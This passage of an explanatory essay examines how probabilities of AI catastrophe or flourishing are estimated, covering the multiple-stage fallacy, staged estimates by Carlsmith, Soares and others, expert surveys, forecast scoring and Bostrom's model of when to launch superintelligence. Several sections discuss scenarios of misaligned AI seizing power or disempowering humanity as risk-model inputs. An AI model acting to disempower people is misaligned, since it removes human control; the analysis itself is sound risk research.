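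Lifland's total is about six times Carlsmith's 5%, although none of his figures for the individual steps is more than double Carlsmith's. Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the total. If two people's estimates differ by just over a third at each of six steps, always in the same direction, their totals will differ sixfold.

The other 95% in Carlsmith's estimate covers more than the futures in which AI goes well. It includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. The remaining 60% or so is the chance that people can build them and still avoid this catastrophe, which includes futures where people misuse AI or the result is mediocre.

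Nate Soares thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) above 90% within our lifetimes. He argues that a leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, which probably requires a lead of several years or very cautious rivals. He also argues that researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology. Soares doesn't give a probability for each requirement, but if there were fifteen independent requirements, each with an 85% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be about 9%.

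The choice of which steps to list can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. If an outcome needs ten independent steps with an 80% chance each, its chance is 11%, whether the outcome is catastrophe or survival. Lifland worries that Carlsmith's list biases readers towards low estimates of risk, because it leads them to ask whether some particular group of AI systems would take over. He would prefer them to look for "win conditions", a term from board games for positions from which victory is likely. Here it means a stable situation in which no developer, however reckless, will release a system that disempowers everyone.

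Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future brings in too many other questions, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI. That is a fair reason to leave those questions out of a report on one kind of catastrophe. But anyone who wants the probability of a good future has to answer them, so Lifland's approach is better for that purpose, even though it is harder.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

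The "multiple-stage fallacy" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for making almost anything look improbable by dividing it into steps. One of his examples was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who described six stages at which Donald Trump's ultimately successful campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three-part explanation of what goes wrong.

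First, people fail to update on the earlier steps. An estimate of Trump's chance at the fifth stage should assume that he has already won the first four, in which case he is a much stronger candidate than he seemed at the start. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver kept picturing the weaker candidate. Even people who know to do this tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing it happen.

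Second, people overlook other routes, so they treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Third, they prefer middling probabilities and are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, and a sceptic can lower that number by adding more steps.

A forecaster's failure to update can change an estimate enormously. Suppose a good outcome needs ten steps and she gives each an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. But perhaps her 80% reflects doubt about what kind of world she lives in. She gives half her credence to a competent world, where every step is certain, and half to a careless one, where each step has an independent 60% chance. Each step still has an average chance of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. The chance of all ten is now

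0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 50.3%.

She can get the same answer by multiplying, provided she updates her probability after each success instead of using 80% for all ten steps. Success at the first step raises her credence in the competent world from 50% to 62.5%, so she should give the second step an 85% chance of success. That chance rises to 89% for the third step, 95% for the fifth and 99.6% for the tenth, because a careless world would almost certainly have failed by then. The product of all ten probabilities is 50.3%.

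Some people dislike the word "fallacy" for multi-stage estimates, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and nobody can refute an estimate just by pointing out that it has stages. Carlsmith, who knew of Yudkowsky's warning, adds that some outcomes really do need many conditions, and that people who guess the conclusion directly may overlook how many. Kaufman points out that web companies routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works much better than estimating the total directly.

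The comparison with web companies is less helpful for AI than it looks. A company can measure the conditional probability of payment directly, by counting how many people who put something in their basket go on to pay. Forecasters have no such data on civilisations that reached the later steps towards a good future, so they have to imagine having got that far, which is where Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong.

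### Kaufman's estimate for cryonics

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Like a favourable outcome from AI, revival would be an enormous benefit that many people think unlikely. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman first worked out how likely success had to be for him to sign up. He estimated that signing up would cost about $300 a year and that he would pay at most about $10,000 a year if success were certain, so he needed a chance of at least 1 in 33.

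He then listed what could go wrong. He might die suddenly, with nobody there to freeze him in time, or the freezing might fail to preserve what makes him who he is. The cryonics company might go bankrupt. Future people might be unable or unwilling to read the information in his brain. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), he and five other people on a bus answered 24 such questions. Their estimated chances of success ranged from 65% to about 1 in 1,500, and his was the lowest.

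Much of the difference between them came from one question, which was how likely current methods, even perfectly carried out, were to fail to preserve everything necessary. One person answered 0% and Kaufman answered 95%. Kaufman had become more pessimistic after reading a neuroscientist's comment that the damage to connections between brain cells could not be repaired. If he had thought preservation certain and kept his other figures, his estimate of the chance of success would have risen twentyfold, to about 1 in 75, which is still less than half of what he needed to sign up.

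Yudkowsky called the 2011 page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, as he had explained in a footnote. He had also tried to update on those earlier successes. For example, he thought the cost of running a simulated brain was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He considered other routes, but gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance and thought the more exotic possibilities even less likely. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had little reason to be biased against it.

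This answers most of the objection about other routes and shows that he understood conditional probability. It cannot show that he updated enough, and he admits this is a weakness of the method. He also admits that his first attempt included several categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure.

The number of questions also affects the estimate. Someone who is sure cryonics will work, but never puts the chance of failure at any step below 5%, ends up with a 29% chance of success over 24 steps (0.95²⁴). In a discussion of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, one commenter expected people's total estimate of failure to grow as they divided the causes more finely. Others, discussing a study of how mechanics judge the causes of car trouble, wished someone had checked the real frequencies. Without that check, we can't tell whether a long list makes people overestimate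 the chance of failure or a short one makes them underestimate it.

According to *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, 436 forecasters on the site Metaculus directly estimated the chance of a successful revival at 5.8%, which is nearly 90 times Kaufman's figure and well above his threshold. But their question was about a person who has already been frozen, so it left out everything that could prevent someone from being frozen. The forecast had also been as high as about 30% in 2021, so a direct estimate can be just as unstable as one made by multiplying the probabilities of many steps.

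### The same error in reverse

Listing many ways for something to happen can make it look more probable than it is. Suppose there are ten hazards, each with a 20% chance of ruining the future. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%. But in the earlier example of a competent and a careless world, where each hazard also has an average chance of 20%, the chance of ruin is only 49.7%. Avoiding each hazard is a step that must go right, so both errors come from ignoring what the items have in common. The same caution applies to anyone who calls near-best futures unlikely because a future can fall short in many different respects. A society wise enough to avoid one serious moral mistake is probably more likely to avoid others.

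Soares anticipated this objection. He accepts that his requirements are correlated, which makes survival more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. He thinks they are correlated because they all depend on how competent humanity is. His estimate of survival therefore cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence, however many problems he lists. He thinks this chance is small, and cites the United States' response to COVID-19, in which he says the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

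His argument therefore depends much less on the length of the list than on how likely he thinks humanity is to become highly competent about AI. Suppose the chance of survival is 60% if humanity does and 1% if it does not. A 10% credence in competence then gives a 6.9% chance of survival. A 40% credence gives 24.6%, and adding ten more problems to the incompetent case could lower that by at most 0.6 percentage points. The pandemic is some evidence against competence, but a critic could answer that humanity also developed effective vaccines within a year.

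Soares's list may also be too short. A reader called titotal objected that it assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Leaving that step out of the product has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human ability in science is probably far below what is possible. He cited a program that played the game of Go against itself for about three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game in 2,500 years. Defeating humanity still deserves its own probability, because an AI would have to act in a messy world against people who resist, without the fixed rules and perfect simulator that Go has.

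### The dispute over 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He lists five ways in which humanity might escape, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If someone does, there is a 70% chance that roughly ordinary training makes them safe enough, and if it does not, a 70% chance that better methods solve the problem in time. Failing that, there is a 60% chance that a near-disaster leads people to shut the systems down, and finally a 20% chance that AI could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that every escape fails is

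0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

He considers even this risk appallingly high. He denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that a candidate who has won three stages will probably win the rest, but even a misaligned AI that arrives without warning might fail to kill everyone. He adds that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the many probabilities an argument requires.

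Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He agrees that reasoning in stages can be useful, but thinks the review commits all three parts of the fallacy. He especially objects to the review taking "the outside view" on each step. A person could divide the next century into years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99% sounds modest for a year like 2093. Multiplying those chances would imply a 63% chance of extinction within the century. He says that someone who has divided the future into detailed conditional scenarios cannot then estimate each one from a vague general impression.

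Harms also thinks the review counts some evidence twice. The third escape applies only if ordinary training has already failed, yet one reason the review gives for optimism about it is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, a standard training method. Noticing that an AI is scheming would not by itself fix the AI. It might frighten people into stopping, but the fourth escape already covers that.

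These objections could raise the risk well above 2.6%. If the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the risk doubles to 5.2%. If the failure of both also lowers the chance of shutting the systems down after a near-disaster to 30%, the risk rises to 9.1%. Nothing in the exchange establishes these lower figures, but the 2.6% estimate depends heavily on how much each failure should lower the chances of success at later steps.

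Harms also had to correct his own argument, because he had taken the second escape to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the system's training. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably used the term for current methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of his section on ordinary training might fail. But the wider reading strengthens his complaint about double counting, because if the second escape covers all the methods in use today, the third has to rely on something new.

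Harms names several routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. One AI system might seize power even though most are well behaved, or people might gradually give up control to stay competitive. People might also use AI to commit an atrocity, and Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates the chance of that at 8%. That is about three times the 2.6% risk in his main calculation, so quoting only the lower figure would badly understate his worry about AI.

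Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, which includes the possibility of a global ban. A person deciding whether to campaign for a ban cannot treat that possibility as a reason to relax, because it depends partly on whether people in her position campaign for one.

### Checking a staged estimate

Anyone who meets a staged estimate can test it without being an expert on AI. These checks cover most of the mistakes described above:

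1. Write down exactly which outcome the final figure describes and what else could happen. "No catastrophe by 2070" includes futures without advanced AI, so it is a poor substitute for "AI goes well".
2. Before judging each step, imagine reading in the news that all the earlier ones have happened, and ask what would best explain that. If the explanation also makes the next step more likely, the next figure should rise.
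3. Look for one hidden factor that affects many steps, such as the competence of governments. Calculate the total once with the factor present and once without it, then average the two results according to how likely the factor is.
4. Merge some steps and estimate again. Carlsmith reduced his six to three, with figures of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. It works better if somebody who has not seen the original figures does it.
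5. Estimate the opposite outcome separately, starting from its own list of requirements. If survival comes to 11% on one list and catastrophe comes to 11% on the other, at least one of them is badly wrong.
6. Give a probability to reaching the outcome by a route that is not on the list. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for this.
7. Change each figure by an amount that a reasonable critic might suggest. If moving one step from 70% to 60% would reverse the decision, that step deserves more research before anyone adds further steps to the list.

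## What experts and forecasters say, and how well people judge small probabilities

Someone who distrusts estimates built from long chains of steps can ask other people for the probability of the whole outcome. AI researchers have answered such questions for more than a decade, and skilled forecasters began doing so more recently. Their answers depend heavily on how a question describes a good future, and hardly anyone has practice telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

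### What AI researchers answer

In the AI Impacts question described earlier, researchers divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They assume that "high-level machine intelligence", AI Impacts' term for machines that outperform people at every task, will one day exist. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give medians for their own surveys and for a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

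| Year | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% |

The question had 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 survey had 524 participants and is only roughly comparable because Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions and the definition of the machines.

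The 2023 mean for "extremely good" was 23%, more than twice the median, because a minority of very hopeful researchers pulled it up. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Among pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome, and 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. A pessimist and an optimist about AI may therefore agree that a very good future has a real chance.

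AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure. Portfolio's article gives no figure for extremely good outcomes, so it does not show whether researchers also came to think those more likely.

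Their fears grew less than this doubling suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median is usually 5% or 10%, and a few different answers can move it from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more to the general extinction question, so the median was 5%. In December 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question, so the median was 10%. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The fall in the median for "extremely good" between 2016 and 2022 could likewise exaggerate a modest loss of optimism.

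The category is vague. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" describes a rate of improvement, so it could fit a world that is still poor but improving fast. Respondents don't have to say how long the improvement lasts or how widely people share it. The question concerns only the impact on humanity, so a future in which people thrive and digital minds suffer might count. Of the three levels of favourable outcome, broad flourishing is probably the closest match, since a near-best future is a much stricter standard. Respondents also assume the machines will exist, so finding the overall probability of an extremely good outcome from them requires multiplying the respondents' estimate by the chance that the machines are built.

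### Who answers, and what they have to judge

Groups with different interests in AI give very different answers. In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some disagreed about what disempowerment means. One counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive, while another thought humanity could lose power permanently without the future being bad. The 25% may therefore include some decent futures, and the remaining 75% includes some mediocre ones.

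Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. The audience also chose from ranges such as 40–60%, while the researchers could give any number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

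Specialists in a 2022 study were far less worried about extinction alone. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Grace and colleagues report that the study's AI experts gave 3% and its existential risk experts 4.75%.

In other polls, respondents said only whether they expected AI's effects to be good. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 48.5% expected a fairly or very good long-term effect on humanity, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey.

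These percentages are shares of the people surveyed, not probabilities. A researcher who is 55% sure that AI will do good counts the same as one who is 99% sure, and neither has said how likely an extremely good outcome is. If every researcher expected a slight improvement and thought anything better impossible, 100% of them would still count as optimists in such a poll.

### Forecasts of particular benefits

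A forecast of one benefit, such as a cure for a disease, is easier to define and eventually check. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In this scenario, AI independently develops new cures for cancer, shortens years of research to days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and writes Pulitzer-worthy novels.

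One commenter argues that the institute probably misreported the answers to this question, so the exact figure of 23% deserves little weight. Even if the figure is right, the chance that AI will find new cures for cancer may differ from it. If the scenario requires all its parts, that chance must be at least 23%, because the cures could arrive without the novels. But if respondents chose the scenario closest to their expectations, part of the 23% belongs to futures with no new cures.

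In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. This scale measures the size of the impact, whether good or bad, and the rise of humans was itself a disaster for many other species.

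Of the experts on the panel, 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Readers who think flourishing is mostly a matter of health and knowledge will find these answers more encouraging than readers who put friendship first.

OpenAI's survey is less informative. OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). OpenAI benefits from this answer, and "sooner" could mean a month sooner or nine years sooner.

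### Rounding, wording and hope

Some of the best-known probabilities express little more than a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely but still far too likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to Smartmania. Such figures are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they are too imprecise for a calculation whose result depends on whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

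Rounding distorts small probabilities most. Someone who thinks an outcome has a 0.2% chance but must answer in whole percentages can write only 0% or 1%, which either rules the outcome out or overstates its probability fivefold. Rounding to the nearest 5% can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, paying 1 unit for a chance at 35 is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 2.86%. Someone whose credence is 2.6% should not pay, but she would if she rounded it to 5%.

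Asking for odds instead of percentages removes some of this pressure, because "1 in 1,000" is as easy to write as "1 in 100", while 0.1% looks overly precise in a column of whole percentages. But people who see a blank after "1 in" may think the answer should be a large number, and may write a million with no reason to prefer it to a thousand. Lower probabilities given in this format are therefore not necessarily more accurate. A researcher can at least ask the same person in both formats and discuss any large difference with them.

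Dividing 100% among categories may create a different bias. A person with no firm view might start with 20% for each of the five outcomes in the AI Impacts question and then adjust. If she adjusts too little, her answers for the least likely outcomes will be too high.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its question on extinction. The survey's data show that framing can matter a great deal, at least for dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would be until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it was to be feasible by fixed years. The answers implied that a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.

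The extinction questions in the 2023 survey show a smaller inconsistency. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and another estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would do so. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe. Yet 51% of the second group gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the first. The gap is small enough to be random variation.

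Hope may also raise people's estimates of good outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, practitioners were more than three times as likely as the public to view AI's long-term impact favourably. But practitioners also know more about AI, so the gap does not prove wishful thinking. Grace and colleagues found that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, which would be odd if their answers merely reflected a cheerful or gloomy mood.

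Fear could bias people in the opposite direction. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates of risk than everyone else, as the person who ran the survey had predicted. Their colleagues may have influenced them, or they may have joined because they already thought the risk was high.

### How little a record of rare events shows

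The obvious way to test a forecaster is to check how often the things she calls unlikely happen. For small probabilities this takes a very long record. Imagine that one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events, another gives 0.1% to each, and none of them happens. The chance of such a run is

- 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% if the first forecaster is right
- 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% if the second is right.

The run therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5. Someone who started undecided between them should now be 71% confident in the second. A run of about 330 questions without an event would be needed to favour her by a factor of 20. A single event among the first 100 would have favoured the first forecaster by a factor of about 4.

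Questions about AI are even harder to learn from because their outcomes are not independent. Many events that forecasters called unlikely may happen together if progress suddenly speeds up, or none may happen if it stalls. A hundred such questions could provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

The Brier score, the standard scoring method, also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the forecaster's average score is (p − q)² higher than the best possible average. Giving 0.1% to an event whose true chance is 1%, a tenfold error, raises her average score by 0.009² = 0.000081. This is less than the 0.01² = 0.0001 added by giving 51% to heads on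 a fair coin.

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On average, the penalty for the tenfold error is about 70 times the penalty for the error about the coin. Tournaments meant to find people who are good at judging small probabilities should use this score, because someone with an excellent Brier score on everyday political questions may have no special skill in telling 0.38% from 3%.

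### Combining forecasts that disagree

Experts can disagree widely even about a fairly precise question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of them gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%. When the probabilities are small, what a person should do can depend on how they are combined.

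Take five forecasts of the same good outcome: 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.4% and their median is 1%. A third method is to convert each forecast to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability:

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0258, or a probability of about 2.5%.

This is the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. A person offered a chance to win 35 units for 1 unit should pay if she trusts the mean, but not if she trusts either of the other two.

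The mean is the right choice if each forecaster has a different model of the world and each model is equally likely to be correct, because the overall probability is then the sum of a fifth of each forecast. But the most hopeful forecast accounts for 10 of the 12.4 percentage points, and without it the mean would be about 3%.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the forecasters share the same information and differ because of random errors in their log-odds. Conveniently, if some news triples everyone's odds, the combined forecast also rises from 2.5% to 7.2% whether the forecasters update before or after their answers are combined. With the ordinary mean, the result is 21% if they update first and 30% if their answers are combined first.

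However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny forecasts. If the lowest of the five were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the combined figure would fall from 2.5% to about 0.6%, and a single answer of 0% would reduce it to zero. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 36% of respondents gave a 0% chance to an extremely good outcome, an extremely bad one, or both. Anyone using this method on the survey would have to replace the zeros with small numbers, and the result would depend on which numbers they picked.

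The median avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how extreme the other forecasts are. It would still be 1% if the two highest forecasts rose to 99%. This protects against careless answers, but it also discards a well-informed person's good reasons for hope.

For advanced AI, the mean is probably the best starting point, because people who disagree about AI usually have different ideas of how the technology and its developers will behave, and don't seem to be making random errors around a shared view. But a decision-maker who uses the mean should find out why the highest forecast is so high. If she gave the most hopeful of the five forecasters 5% of the weight instead of 20%, and divided the rest equally among the other four, the combined figure would fall from 12.4% to about 5.4%.

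### Past forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have tended to be too low. The LEAP panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR, which produces the measure, added a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.

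Longer-range forecasts have moved in both directions. Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, cites an earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. In the AI Impacts surveys, the comparable date was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The latest revisions suggest that researchers had underestimated the pace. But researchers later postponed their predictions for 15 of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey.

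None of these dates has arrived, and when one does, people may disagree about whether the forecast came true. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said artificial general intelligence already exists, while 3.9% said nobody can build it. The LEAP panel handles this by forecasting whether most of its members will agree that such a system exists. Researchers could test forecasts of broad flourishing in a similar way, but panel members would probably find it harder to agree on whether a society is flourishing than on whether a machine can do a job.

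Accuracy about AI capabilities is only weak evidence of good judgement about outcomes. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's path. Good outcomes depend heavily on these factors, including how governments and companies behave. The LEAP results also suggest that people can agree about capabilities but differ about outcomes. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probabilities for how much AI will matter by 2040, but 69.8% of superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

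As with the scientific results discussed earlier, unexpectedly fast progress should make a forecaster more hopeful about broad flourishing if she doubted it because she thought AI would stay too weak to cure many diseases, but probably less hopeful if she expected companies to build powerful systems before they could control them.

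## Accepting a high risk for a chance of a much longer life

A chance of a few per cent can determine which option is best if the prize is large enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a case where the prize is a much longer life for everyone now alive. He asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be in their interest. In the favourable outcome, humanity survives the launch and medicine then stops ageing. In the unfavourable one, everyone dies at once.

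Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes.

### Now or never

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average.

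Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The chance of success, 1 − x, must therefore be more than 40/1,400, or 1/35, which is about 2.9%. So launching raises life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below about 97%. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of giving up 1 unit for a small chance at 35.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is a long time. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also considers better lives. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year is now, the limit would rise to 67%.

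### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient who expects surgeons to improve may do better to postpone the operation. Bostrom's second model allows for this by assuming that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting has a cost, because about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

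The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the years she would then gain. Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate after a success (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the speed at which the risk falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

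(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, so r is about 0.105. Under the rule, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%, after 9.4 years. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of success from 81.4% to 83.2%, a relative gain of 2.3%, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, so further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

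In the model, an early launch is best when the risk falls either very slowly or very quickly. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little, and it is best to launch immediately at a 50% risk. If it falls by 90% a year, a wait of 1.7 years is enough. If it doesn't fall at all, the choice is again between launching now and never launching, so it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives about 31, so the table entry looks like an error.

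### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Most people care somewhat less about benefits the further away they are. Bostrom models this by discounting each year of life by 3% for every year of delay, on top of the chance of dying first. In the now-or-never choice, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The prize falls from 35 times as good as the status quo to less than twice as good, and the break-even chance of success rises from 2.9% to about 56%.

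Bostrom then supposes that life after a success would be twice as good as life now, which makes launching more attractive again. Finally, he adjusts for the diminishing value of extra years. Ten more years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. This makes people averse to risk, because each year they could lose is worth more to them than each year they could gain.

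The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waits come from Bostrom's tables, and most of the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait if the risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| And a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
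| And life twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The highest acceptable risk varies by more than 50 percentage points if the choice is now or never, but for someone who can wait for a safer launch, the risk at launch stays between 15% and 25%. That person's decision therefore depends much less on debatable assumptions about the longer life.

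A simpler example isolates the effect of diminishing value by leaving out discounting and quality of life. If a life of T more years is worth T^(1−g), the break-even chance of success is (40/1,400)^(1−g). Every year counts equally when g is 0, and extra years lose value faster when g is higher. The middle column of the next table gives the break-even chance for a smaller gamble, in which success doubles a person's remaining years and failure kills her immediately.

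| g | Chance needed to double one's remaining years | Chance needed to go from 40 years to 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.9% |
| 0.26 | 60% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 70% |

Readers can use the middle column to estimate their own g. Someone who would risk immediate death to double her remaining years only if the chance of success were at least 93% has a g of about 0.9. If the formula describes her, she should also refuse a 50% chance of 1,400 years. Bostrom uses 0.26 because studies in health economics typically find values between 0.15 and 0.35. Those values would put the break-even chance between about 5% and 10%. Someone with a g in that range who agrees with Soares that ruin is more than 90% likely would be close to indifferent.

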